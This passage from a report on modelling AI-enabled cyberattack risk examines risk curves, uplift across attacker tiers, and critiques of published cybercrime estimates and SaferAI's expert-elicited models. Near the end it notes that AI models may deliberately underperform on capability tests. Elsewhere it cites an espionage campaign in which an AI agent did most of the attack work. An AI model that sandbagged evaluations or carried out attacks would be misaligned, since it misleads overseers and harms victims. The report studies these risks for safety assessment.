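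Taleb and Cirillo also distinguish several ways of imposing a limit. The table removes attacks above the limit and spreads their probability over smaller ones. An analyst could instead count each attack above the limit as costing exactly the limit. For the lower exponent and a $10 billion limit, this raises expected annual harm only from $61.5 million to $64.7 million, but changes the frequency of $10 billion attacks from zero to once in 3,200 years.

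## Uplift that differs between attackers and targets

National attack figures combine fraudsters who send messages in bulk, gangs that extort companies and state hackers who spend months on one target. AI may help some of them far more than others. A model can give each group its own attempt rate, success probability and severity distribution, and then add the curves:

λ(x) = Σ N_k · p_k · S_k(x)

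A group k can be a type of attacker, a type of target or a pairing of the two, as long as each attack belongs to only one group. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) separates its nine types of cyberattack in this way.

Suppose AI multiplies the frequency of successful attacks by group k by m_k, through either attempts or success, and leaves every S_k(x) alone. The total curve at x then rises by the factor

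m(x) = Σ w_k(x) · m_k

where w_k(x) is group k's baseline share of the attacks that cause harm of at least x. If novices carry out most small attacks and specialists most large ones, this factor changes along the curve. A pure change in frequency inside one group therefore changes the shape of the total.

To see how much, split the invented country's ten successful attacks a year between two groups. Novices make 900 attempts and succeed in 1% of them, with a tail exponent of 2. Specialists make ten attempts and succeed in 10%, with an exponent of 1.25 because they choose richer targets. Both tails start at $1 million. The table gives attacks per year:

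| Harm of at least | Baseline | Novice attempts × 3 | Specialist attempts × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 10 | 28 | 12 |
| $10m | 0.146 | 0.326 | 0.259 |
| $100m | 0.0041 | 0.0059 | 0.0104 |
| $1bn | 0.00019 | 0.00020 | 0.00054 |
| Expected annual harm | $23m | $59m | $33m |

Tripling the novices' attempts adds $36 million a year but makes billion-dollar attacks only 10% more frequent, while tripling the specialists' attempts adds $10 million a year and makes billion-dollar attacks almost three times as frequent. As in the worm example, average severity also changes, falling from $2.3 million to $2.1 million in the novice case and rising to $2.75 million in the specialist case.

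The limit of 1/p on gains from a higher success rate also varies between targets. It is a factor of 2 for small firms if attacks on them succeed half the time, and a factor of 100 for major banks if attacks on them succeed 1% of the time. Where the best-defended targets are also the most valuable, the success rate has the most room to rise for attacks that would cause the largest losses.

### Lower average success, higher risk

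Newcomers can lower the average success rate while raising the risk. Suppose specialists make 10 attempts a year against a set of targets and succeed once. AI then leads newcomers to make another 20 attempts a year against the same targets, and 2% of these succeed. The expected number of successes rises by 40%, from 1 to 1.4 a year, but the average success rate falls from 10% to 4.7% because there are now 30 attempts. If successful attacks by newcomers do as much harm as those by specialists, the curve for these targets rises by 40% at every level of harm.

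The average success rate can fall even if AI helps every attacker. If the specialists' success rate also rose to 12%, 30 attempts would produce 1.6 successes, an average of 5.3%. A security company that tracked only the share of attacks it stopped would see an improvement from 90% to almost 95%.

Newcomers could reduce the risk only by making the specialists less successful, for instance by putting defenders on alert. The specialists' success rate would have to fall from 10% to 6% to offset the newcomers' 0.4 successes.

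### A $500 billion baseline

The most detailed published example of a model with several groups is a cyber model from July 2026, which starts from an estimate of what cybercrime costs the world now. That estimate comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, who compared 27 sources and arrived at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It has three parts:

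- about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals
- about $200 billion in direct losses and response costs for businesses and institutions
- about $100 billion in spending on defence

The business figure comes from a UK government survey in which 43% of businesses reported a breach in the past year. Of those, 16% suffered a harmful outcome, and their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Averaged over all businesses, this is about $730 each. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply that by 3 to include other incidents, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK to the world. The result is just under $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion. The factor of 3 is their own judgement, and the factor of 32 assumes that losses are proportional to GDP.

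The estimate for individuals starts from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults that implies a loss of $49 per person from six kinds of crime. It also depends on an estimate of the share of all cybercrime that these six represent. The paper's table gives 14% for 2024, but the calculation beside it uses an older figure of 30%. With 14%, losses to individuals would be about $440 billion and the total about $740 billion, still inside the paper's interval.

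They leave out lost revenue from business interruption, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security. These could be a large part of the cost of the worst attacks. The survey is also unreliable for estimating the cost of such attacks, because it collected cost data from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees. As Lukosiute and colleagues point out, the average could depend heavily on whether the sample included one very large employer.

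### Ten pathways

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) divides the $500 billion among ten attack pathways in five tiers, from low-skilled criminals (tier 1) to state hackers (tier 5). It then estimates the harm that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. For each pathway, it multiplies the extra attempts by their success rate and by the harm per success, which AI doesn't change.

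| Tier and pathway | Baseline attempts | Baseline success | Harm per success | Extra attempts | Success of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Phishing and account takeover | 80m | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| 1: Common malware | 20m | 10% | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| 2: Business email fraud | 2m | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15.0bn |
| 2: Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
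| 3: Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4m | 10% | 60% | $12.0bn |
| 3: Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4m | 10% | 60% | $6.0bn |
| 4: Unknown software flaws, hardened targets | 2,500 | 20% | $50m | 5% | 1% | $0.06bn |
| 4: Attacks through suppliers or shared software | 700 | 10% | $500m | 5% | 1% | $0.18bn |
| 5: Critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3bn | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01bn |
| 5: National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10bn | 2% | 0.1% | under $0.01bn |

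With these illustrative inputs, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year, or 13.6% of the baseline. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten rows to total $500 billion. They describe the values as their own priors, unfit for decisions about releasing a model until someone validates them. They give no uncertainty range for the uplift. Across the baseline interval, the added harm would range from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

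The paper calls the change an expansion of both volume and success, but most of the increase comes from volume. If the extra attempts in tiers 1 to 3 succeeded only as often as existing ones, they would still add $55 billion. The higher success rates add just $12 billion more because they apply only to the extra attempts. The paper's general formula also allows AI to help with attacks that would have happened anyway. Giving existing attackers in tiers 1 to 3 the same higher success rates would add $96.5 billion, more than the whole published figure.

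### The curve behind the total

Anterola and colleagues report expected harm, not a risk curve, but we can build a curve from their inputs by adding up successes, starting with the most harmful pathway. The table below shows this report's calculation. The curve has steps because every success on a pathway causes the same harm.

| Harm of at least | Successes per year, baseline | Added with AI | Increase |
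|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10.5 million | 2.4 million | 22.5% |
| $250,000 | 478,000 | 79,500 | 17% |
| $4m | 38,100 | 4,500 | 12% |
| $50m | 577 | 1.6 | 0.3% |
| $500m | 77 | 0.35 | 0.5% |
| $3bn | 7.2 | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| $10bn | 1.2 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |

AI raises the left end of this curve by more than a fifth and barely changes the right end. Applying the 13.6% rise in expected harm to the whole curve would give ten extra attacks a year of $500 million or more, about 30 times the model's figure.

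The total also depends only weakly on what the AI can do. The 60% success rate in tier 3 comes from Mythos Preview fully solving AISI's simulated company network in six of ten runs. For a model that never solved the network, Anterola and colleagues set the harm added in tier 3 to zero, and the total is still $49.9 billion. Going from no solutions to six in ten raises the total by 36%. Over the same range, the increase in attacks costing at least $4 million goes from almost nothing to 12%.

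Better defence could reduce the added harm from tiers 1 and 2. The model gives defenders no benefit from AI, but these tiers account for 73% of the added harm, and Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature there. If defensive AI halved the added harm in these tiers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, while the increase at $4 million and above would stay at 12%. Lukosiute and colleagues expect small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries to gain less from defensive AI than large companies.

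### Why the tail hardly moves

Two assumptions about tiers 4 and 5 keep the tail unchanged. Newcomers in those tiers succeed at most 1% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for existing attackers, and existing attackers get no uplift. In the pathway that exploits unknown flaws in hardened organisations, including the newcomers lowers average success from 20% to 19.1% but raises harm by $0.06 billion.

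Anterola and colleagues justify this by arguing that state-level operations need rare access, long-term stealth and strategic intent, which a model like Mythos Preview wouldn't supply. The argument is plausible for newcomers but less convincing for skilled teams that already have access and patience. Those teams could use AI for the technical work, as the operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign did.

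The next table changes only tiers 4 and 5:

| Assumption for tiers 4 and 5 | Added harm | Increase, $4m or more | Increase, $500m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $67.9bn | 11.8% | 0.5% |
| Newcomers succeed as often as existing attackers | $71.3bn | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| As published, and existing attackers' success rates rise by a fifth | $85.9bn | 12.1% | 20% |

The model raises tier 3's success rate by one fifth, from 50% to 60%. Applying the same proportional rise to existing attackers in the top tiers would increase the published total by about a quarter, but it would multiply the growth in attacks of $500 million or more by about 45.

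Anterola and colleagues rate their assumption about uplift in tiers 4 and 5 as having low importance because those tiers contribute little of the added harm. But those tiers account for $90 billion of the baseline harm, and they contribute little added harm only because of that assumption. For a public release, the rating doesn't affect the verdict, because the total added harm is far above their $1 billion reference level either way. It does matter when access is limited to vetted customers. For that case, they multiply the added harm by a factor that rises from 0.001 in tier 1 to 0.09 in tier 5, because state hackers can pose as legitimate users. The published inputs then give $0.32 billion of added harm. If existing attackers in the top tiers also succeeded a fifth more often, the added harm would be $1.4 billion, which is above the reference level.

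Uplift for novices could also affect the tail indirectly. Anterola and colleagues add the pathways as if they were separate, but acknowledge that stolen credentials can be used in ransomware attacks on large companies. If skilled gangs bought the credentials stolen in 1.9 million extra successful phishing attacks, their attacks would become easier too.

### Two values for one success rate

The model contains two estimates of how often an attack on a large company succeeds, 0.60 and 0.084. The higher one comes from AISI's simulated network. Anterola and colleagues calculated the lower one by multiplying success rates for the phases of an attack, from initial access to making money. They took these rates from Barrett and colleagues' model of ransomware against smaller firms. They treat both figures as estimates of the same quantity, use 0.60 for the total and leave the sevenfold gap as an open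 question.

Part of the gap arises because AISI's test began with access to the network and ended before an attacker could profit. Leaving out the phases for gaining access and making a profit, which have rates of 0.60 and 0.80, raises the product of the phase rates from 0.084 to 0.17. This is still well below the test's 0.60, though compatible with the three solutions in ten runs that AISI first reported. The rest of the gap could be because the test had no active defenders, or because the phase rates describe a different kind of attack.

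If we use 0.084 for the extra attempts, the added harm falls from $67.9 billion to $52.4 billion, and the increase in attacks of $4 million or more falls from 12% to 1.7%. The choice therefore affects the middle of the curve much more than the total. It also raises a question about the baseline, in which attackers without AI succeed 50% of the time.

The top tiers have the same problem. Multiplying the phase rates gives 1.4% in tier 4 and 0.4% in tier 5, but the baseline uses 10% to 20%.

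### Seventy-seven very large attacks a year

The baseline implies 77 attacks a year that cost $500 million or more. *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, describes a dataset of 24 of the costliest recorded incidents since 1998. A version in The Loop's *Surprising stats: the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* contains 21 that cost at least $800 million in 2023 prices, or about 0.8 a year. The model implies 7.2 a year above that level, nine times as many.

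The gap is probably wider at $500 million. With a tail exponent of 1.5, lowering the cut-off from $800 million to $500 million would double the recorded number to about 1.6 a year, compared with 77 in the model. Using the low end of the baseline interval would divide every frequency in the model by five, which would still leave 15 a year.

The list leaves out attacks on single companies, such as the one that cost the credit agency Equifax $1.4 billion, and attacks that nobody has discovered. But 70 of the model's 77 are attacks through suppliers or shared software, which usually hit many organisations at once, so missing records are unlikely to explain a gap of this size. The more likely cause is that Anterola and colleagues chose the rows to reach a total, which doesn't determine the number of very large attacks. The total also includes $100 billion of defence spending, which they distribute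 among the pathways as if successful attacks had caused it. Using the phase products as success rates in tiers 4 and 5 would reduce the 77 to about ten, closer to the record, but the baseline would no longer add up to $500 billion.

The percentage increases in the top tiers don't depend on these counts. On each pathway, the increase equals the share of extra attempts times the ratio of the new success rate to the old one. For attacks through suppliers, this is 5% × 1%/10%, or 0.5%. The comparison with recorded incidents therefore casts doubt on the absolute number of large attacks, but it can't test whether AI would leave the tail unchanged.

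Recorded catastrophes are also much larger than the model's. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts total losses from 1998 to 2024 at $326.4 billion, an average of $13.1 billion per event. That average exceeds the $10 billion cost of the worst attack in the model. The four most recent events were smaller, totaling $5.7 billion, although War on the Rocks puts their total at $8 billion to $10 billion. One of the four, the CrowdStrike outage, was caused by a faulty software update, not an attack.

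The model's curve is zero above $10 billion, with or without AI, so it leaves out the worst worms that Halstead and Righetti consider. It also leaves out a scenario from a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, in which an attack on the US grid cuts power to some 100 million people for about a week. That would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded attack on a grid. An analyst could add attacks this large as an eleventh pathway, but would have to estimate their baseline frequency without any past cases.

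## Uncertain uplift turns one curve into a family

Nobody knows any uplift multiplier exactly. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was compatible with AI multiplying novices' success rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62. An analyst can represent this uncertainty by giving each uplift parameter a probability distribution instead of a single value. Each possible value then has its own risk curve, and the pattern of these curves depends on which parameter is uncertain.

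### Uncertain frequency gives a band

Suppose AI multiplies the number of attempts in the invented country by 1.5, 3 or 6, and the analyst thinks all three equally likely. On logarithmic axes the three curves are parallel. The highest is four times the lowest, both for attacks of $10 million or more and for those of $10 billion or more. The mean curve, which averages the three frequencies at each level of harm, is also parallel. It is 3.5 times the baseline, since the multipliers average 3.5, and 17% above the middle curve.

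The $500 billion cybercrime baseline that Anterola and colleagues use has this kind of uncertainty, with a 90% interval that spans a factor of ten. Because they hold the harm per success fixed, that range can only reflect uncertainty about the number of attacks, which rises or falls by the same factor at every level of harm.

Calculating the chance of an attack over several years requires the whole family of curves, not just the mean. At baseline, the invented country has 0.08 attacks a year of $25 million or more. With the mean multiplier of 3.5, the chance of a decade without one is exp(−2.8), or 6%. But the true multiplier applies in all ten years, so an error in it doesn't average out, while good and bad luck partly do. If the true multiplier is 1.5, the chance of a decade without such an attack is 30%, and averaging over the three possible multipliers gives 13%.

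Uncertainty about the success probability p also gives a band of parallel curves, but no curve can exceed 1/p times the baseline. If p starts at 1%, multipliers of 1.5, 3 and 6 give the same band as before. If p starts at 20%, they give 30%, 60% and an impossible 120%. Capping the last value at 100% limits the top curve to five times the baseline and lowers the mean curve from 3.5 to 3.2 times the baseline. An analyst can avoid impossible values by putting a distribution between 0 and 1 on p instead of putting one on the multiplier.

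The band widens when attempts and success are both uncertain. Suppose the 90% range for each multiplier extends a factor of three either side of its median. If both are lognormal and their errors are independent, the range for their product extends a factor of 4.7 either side rather than nine, because the two multipliers are rarely extreme in the same direction at once.

### An uncertain tail exponent gives a fan

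Now suppose the country has exactly ten attacks a year of $1 million or more, but the tail exponent α could be 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5 with equal probability. All three curves start from the same point and spread out as harm increases. The table gives attacks per year:

| Harm of at least | α = 1.1 | α = 1.3 | α = 1.5 | Mean curve | Mean ÷ middle curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 0.794 | 0.501 | 0.316 | 0.537 | 1.07 |
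| $100m | 0.0631 | 0.0251 | 0.01 | 0.0327 | 1.30 |
| $1bn | 0.00501 | 0.00126 | 0.000316 | 0.00220 | 1.74 |
| $10bn | 0.000398 | 0.000063 | 0.00001 | 0.000157 | 2.49 |

The highest curve is 2.5 times the lowest at $10 million and 40 times the lowest at $10 billion. The mean curve moves away from the middle one because the smallest exponent's share of the average grows from 49% to 84% over that range. The best guess of 1.3 alone implies an attack of $10 billion or more once in 16,000 years, while the average over all three exponents implies one every 6,400 years.

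Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, proves the general result that, far enough into the tail, a weighted mixture of power laws behaves like the one with the smallest exponent, however improbable that exponent is. In the example, the mean curve's slope falls from 1.3 at $1 million to 1.14 at $10 billion and keeps approaching 1.1.

The smallest exponent may dominate the average only at very large harms. If α has a 99% chance of being 1.3 and a 1% chance of being 1.1, the smaller exponent contributes half of the average only where x^0.2 = 99, which is at about $9,500 trillion, or dozens of times the world's annual output. The probability given to the smallest exponent therefore still matters for any harm that could happen.

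*Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (Taleb, 2016) shows that uncertainty about α also raises expected annual harm. The three exponents give $110 million, $43 million and $30 million a year, which average $61 million, 41% more than the middle exponent alone gives. Taleb finds that the effect persists when harm has an upper limit, but the limit can shrink it considerably. If no attack can exceed $10 billion, the average is $45 million, only 12% more than the middle exponent gives under the same limit. Without a limit, expected annual harm is infinite if an exponent of 1 or less has any nonzero probability, and several estimates for cyber losses are that low.

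### Averaging rival models

The analyst may also be unsure which mechanism is at work. Take three of the models that each triple the country's expected annual harm to $90 million: three times as many attempts, a tail exponent of 1.125, and a new class of $10 billion attacks. With equal weights, they give these frequencies per year:

| Harm of at least | Attempts × 3 | Exponent 1.125 | New class | Average | Share of average from new-class model |
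|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 0.949 | 0.750 | 0.322 | 0.674 | 16% |
| $100m | 0.03 | 0.0562 | 0.016 | 0.0341 | 16% |
| $1bn | 0.000949 | 0.00422 | 0.0063 | 0.00383 | 55% |
| $10bn | 0.00003 | 0.000316 | 0.00601 | 0.00212 | 95% |

The averaged frequency at $10 billion is once in 470 years, which matches none of the three models. They give once in 33,000, 3,200 and 166 years. The average depends mostly on the probability the analyst assigns to the new class, which is in the model that gives once in 166 years. Lowering that model's weight from a third to 10%, and dividing the rest equally between the other two, changes the average to once in 1,300 years. A weight of 1% gives once in 4,300 years.

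*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, discusses what to do with rival models. One option is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how likely it is to predict well. The paper notes that this method has given weather forecasters well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges. But forecasters can check their models against new weather every day, while nobody has comparable evidence about $10 billion cyberattacks. Ten years without such an attack would, by itself, lower the new-class model's weight only from 33% to 32%.

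Jackson and colleagues also see value in keeping the models separate, since disagreement between them shows which assumptions matter most. Separate models seem better for rare, large attacks, because a reader who sees only "once in 470 years" can't tell that the figure depends almost entirely on one disputed assumption. The average is still useful to someone who needs a single probability, such as an insurer setting a price, provided the weights and the separate curves appear next to it.

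Jackson and colleagues argue that we can be more confident in a result when models built on different assumptions agree on it. That holds only for the quantity on which they agree. The three models here give the same expected annual harm but differ 200-fold at $10 billion.

They add that the same measure may work best in different models even if the models' estimates of harm differ. In these three models, however, the best measure is not the same. Halving the number of ordinary attempts would save $45 million a year in both the model with more attempts and the model with a lower exponent, while blocking the new class would save nothing in either. In the new-class model, halving ordinary attempts would save $15 million a year and blocking the new class would save $60 million.

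### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Assigning a distribution to every parameter takes a lot of work. For example, in December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published nine cyber models by Murray and colleagues, each covering a particular type of attacker, target and method, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success probability and the damage per successful attack. The success probability is the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps.

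Murray and colleagues connected these factors to AI capability using two sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked each set by difficulty and picked five tasks from it. For each picked task, experts imagined an AI model that could reliably solve everything up to that difficulty but nothing harder, and estimated each factor for attackers who had that model. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

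Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom SaferAI approached agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small firms, which required about 50 such answers from each expert. This was a modified Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons, and then answer again. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional profiles, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

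Murray and colleagues then combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random draws), as Righetti did. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from a distribution fitted to that expert's answers, and returns one value for expected annual harm.

Drawing all the values from one expert at a time matters because mixing experts' answers can change the average harm. Suppose one expert thinks AI will quadruple both the number of attackers and the damage per attack, while another thinks it will change neither. Harm would be multiplied by 16 under the first expert's answers and by 1 under the second's, an average of 8.5. Combining one expert's estimate of attackers with the other's estimate of damage would add two cases in which harm is multiplied by 4, lowering the average to 6.25.

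### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues ran the models for the best AI available in October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest benchmark tasks. With the October 2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. It decreased in the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts attributed these decreases to AI tools sometimes misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down.

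Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges with AI than the baseline had. For quantities such as damage, the method uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. Suppose the baseline damage has a minimum of $1 million, a most likely value of $2 million and a maximum of $15 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. With AI, the three values might be $1.5 million, $2.2 million and $4 million. The most likely value has risen by 10%, but the mean has fallen by 40%, to $2.4 million. An apparent fall in risk can therefore come from overconfident estimates rather than from anything to do with attackers.

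Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of the four multipliers to find out which factor mattered most. If the number of attackers doubles, attempts per attacker stay the same, the chance of success rises by half and damage per successful attack rises by a third, total harm quadruples. On a log scale, the number of attackers then accounts for 50% of the change, the chance of success for 29% and damage for 21%. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and a factor that was crucial in one was often negligible in another.

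Attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' estimates assumed that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would stop attackers from making many more attempts. In eight scenarios, this result rests on one language model's estimates, made before Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which an agent did most of the work. It is weak evidence about attackers who can run many agents at once.

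Murray and colleagues also looked at volume uplift, the factor by which the total number of attempts changes. It was largest for phishing and for data breaches by low-skilled criminals. Volume fell for espionage with 2025 AI, probably for the same reasons that expected harm fell.

They found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware gangs move up to larger victims. The numbers of attackers and successful attacks rose substantially for small firms but only a little for large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more at large facilities than at small ones, especially with the hypothetical AI, but the number of successful attacks grew less. If these results are right, the risk curve rises more at low levels of harm than at high levels.

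The human experts disagreed widely about quantities, and more so as the benchmark tasks got harder. They disagreed less about probabilities, and that disagreement stayed much the same. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. The experts also varied in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from the group's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

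On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimated increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. Totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

Jackson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on SaferAI's models, raise a more basic concern that the method is circular, because the simulated experts are the same kind of system whose risk they are estimating. Closer agreement with human experts would not prove the simulated estimates right either, because nobody knows whether the human estimates are accurate.

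SaferAI tested its review of the baseline models. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three. For example, they had raised one from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and covered only probabilities, on which experts agree most.

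The results are also dated. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best models solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. On the factors that depend on Cybench, these models nearly matched the hypothetical AI of 2025.

### Wider uncertainty is not a heavier tail

In almost every scenario, the distribution of annual harm gets wider as AI becomes more capable. This spread reflects only the experts' uncertainty about mean annual harm, so it can't be used to infer the severity of individual attacks. Murray and colleagues describe the widening as an increase in tail risk, but it doesn't show that very large attacks become a bigger share of all attacks.

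Suppose an expert is certain that the invented country will have ten attacks a year with a mean of $3 million and α = 1.5. Every run of the simulation returns $30 million, so the simulated chance of a $100 million year is zero, even though a single attack of that size or larger happens once a century on average. A second expert is certain that every attack costs exactly $3 million but thinks there could be anywhere from 10 to 90 a year. The distribution then runs from $30 million to $270 million, although no attack can cost more than $3 million.

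An analyst needs two loops to estimate the probability of a bad year. The outer loop draws the parameters, as SaferAI's single loop does. For each draw, an inner loop simulates many years, with a random number of attacks and a random severity for each attack. Murray and colleagues mention this two-level method as a possible extension but leave it out to keep the model simple. Their method paper lists the probability that annual damages exceed some amount as an example of what the models can provide, but with a single loop the models provide the probability that *expected* annual damages exceed that amount.

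The choice of distributions also excludes some possibilities. Murray and colleagues use bounded distributions throughout, partly because these rule out impossible values. Bounds make sense for a probability, which has to be between 0 and 1, but damage per attack has no obvious maximum. A PERT distribution nevertheless gives zero probability to anything above its upper limit, which comes from fitting a curve to a few numbers from each expert. Righetti's lognormal distribution for epidemic deaths, by contrast, leaves a small probability for values far above the range he gives.

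Even so, the human experts' results for ransomware were so skewed that more than three quarters of the simulated values were below the mean, which SaferAI reports as the uplift. The skew increased with AI capability, probably because the experts had to imagine systems that didn't exist yet.

The models represent damage only by its mean, so they have no tail exponent. Uncertainty in them can widen the band of curves, but it can't make the curves spread further apart as damage increases. The models also omit entirely new kinds of attack, which Murray and colleagues say would need a different approach. In the equal-weight average above, a new kind of attack accounted for 95% of the frequency at $10 billion.

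Experts can answer questions about severity more directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, asked them to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. This gives catastrophe its own probability instead of averaging it with lesser harms. But the levels are broad and describe total harm over the period, so the answers don't show whether an expert expects many attacks or a few severe ones.

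For a risk curve, it would be more useful to ask each expert how many attacks a year they expect above each of two or more loss amounts. An expert who expects 0.3 attacks a year with losses of $10 million or more, and 0.003 with losses of $1 billion or more, has implied a tail exponent of 1 over that range. Nine experts would give nine exponents, enough to draw a first family of curves.

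## When attempts, success and harm change together

Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak or strong. If it is weak, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does 1 unit of harm. If it is strong, they make 3,000 attempts, 3% succeed, and each success does 3 units. Expected annual harm is 10 units with weak AI and 270 with strong AI, which average 140. An analyst who averaged each part first would multiply 2,000 attempts by a 2% success rate and 2 units of harm per success, and get only 80.

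The product of averages is too low because the high values occur together. For attempts and success alone,

average of N·p = (average N) · (average p) + covariance of N and p

The covariance of attempts and success rate is the average product of their deviations from their averages. Attempts are 1,000 above average when the success rate is one percentage point above average, and 1,000 below when it is one point below. The product is 10 in both cases, so the covariance is 10. The average number of successes is the product of the two averages plus the covariance, or 40 + 10 = 50.

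If high values of one factor occurred with low values of the others, multiplying the averages would overestimate expected harm. Suppose strong AI brought 3,000 attempts a year, with a 1% success rate and 1 unit of harm per success, while weak AI brought 1,000 attempts, with a 3% success rate and 3 units per success. The separate averages would still multiply to 80 units, but expected annual harm would be 30 units with strong AI and 90 with weak AI, an average of 60.

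The error from using separate averages can be larger in the tail. If one unit is the invented country's mean of $3 million per attack and α = 1.5, attacks that cause $1 billion or more in harm happen 0.0076 times a year on average in the original example. Using the separate averages gives 0.0036. The true figure is 2.1 times as high, compared with 1.75 times for expected annual harm.

The formula λ(x) = N·p·S(x) is still correct for any one year if p describes the attempts attackers made and S(x) describes the attacks that succeeded. Errors arise when an analyst multiplies separately estimated averages, or changes one factor and leaves the others at baseline.

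### Why the parts move together

The table shows the second kind of error in the invented country, which starts with 0.01 attacks a year that cause $100 million or more in harm. In each row, the analyst measures one change correctly and misses another that comes with it. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Cause | Measured change | Missed change | $100m attacks per year, measured change only | $100m attacks per year, both changes |
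|---|---|---|---|---|
| One capability affects everything | Success × 3 | Attempts × 3, harm × 3 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Success attracts attackers | Success × 3 | Attempts × 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attackers choose fewer, larger attacks | Attempts × 0.5 | Harm × 4 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Defenders respond to volume | Attempts × 3 | Success × 0.6, harm × 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| AI also helps defenders | Success × 3 | Success × 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

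An AI agent that plans better might run more attacks, succeed more often and do more damage after each break-in. The curve then moves up and to the right, and a model that includes only the higher success rate badly understates the tail. Similarly, in a bank lending example from Vose Software's *Basel II*, expected and extreme losses are both considerably higher when the same economic forces drive the chance of default and the size of the loss.

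Errors in different risk models can share a cause too. Murray and colleagues point out that tests may understate what an AI model can do, because the testers don't draw out its full abilities or because the model deliberately underperforms. Every risk model that relies on those tests would then give estimates that are too low, and adding more such risk models wouldn't correct the error.

A higher success rate also makes attacking more profitable. If an attempt costs $2,000 and a success earns $100,000, an attacker loses $1,000 per attempt on average at a 1% success rate and gains $1,000 at 3%. People who had stayed out may now start attacking. If they do as much harm per success as existing attackers, the curve rises by the same factor everywhere, and a model with fixed N understates the tail. The rise is smaller if newcomers succeed less often. To account for such newcomers, Righetti doubled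 the readiness of people without a PhD, but nobody has measured how strongly attackers respond to better odds.

Attackers may also give up many small attacks for fewer large ones. In the table's example, successful attacks fall from ten a year to five, but those of $100 million or more become four times as frequent. The new curve is lower than the old one below about $1.6 million and higher above it. Someone who counted only attempts would expect half as many large attacks as before, which is one-eighth of the true number. If the old and new patterns are equally likely, multiplying separate averages overstates the frequency of attacks of $100 million or more, giving 0.030 a year instead of 0.025.

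When defenders respond to an increase in attacks by patching and monitoring, p falls, and harm may fall too if they contain intrusions sooner. In the example, a model that triples N and changes nothing else overstates the tail by a factor of 2.3. But defenders learn mostly from common attacks. If their new measures stop only small attacks, the curve falls on the left, but its right end stays as high as the simple model predicts.

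AI that helps attackers can help defenders too. Suppose weak AI multiplies attackers' success by 1.5 while defensive AI cuts it by 20%, for a net factor of 1.2. Strong AI multiplies it by 6 while defensive AI cuts it by 70%, for a net factor of 1.8. If the two cases are equally likely, the average net factor is 1.5. Multiplying the separate averages gives 2.06, so treating the attackers' and defenders' gains as independent overstates the risk. Ignoring delays in defense understates it. If strong AI reaches attackers three months before defenders can use it, the net factor averages 2.85 over the first year instead of 1.8.

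### The dispute over terrorism risk

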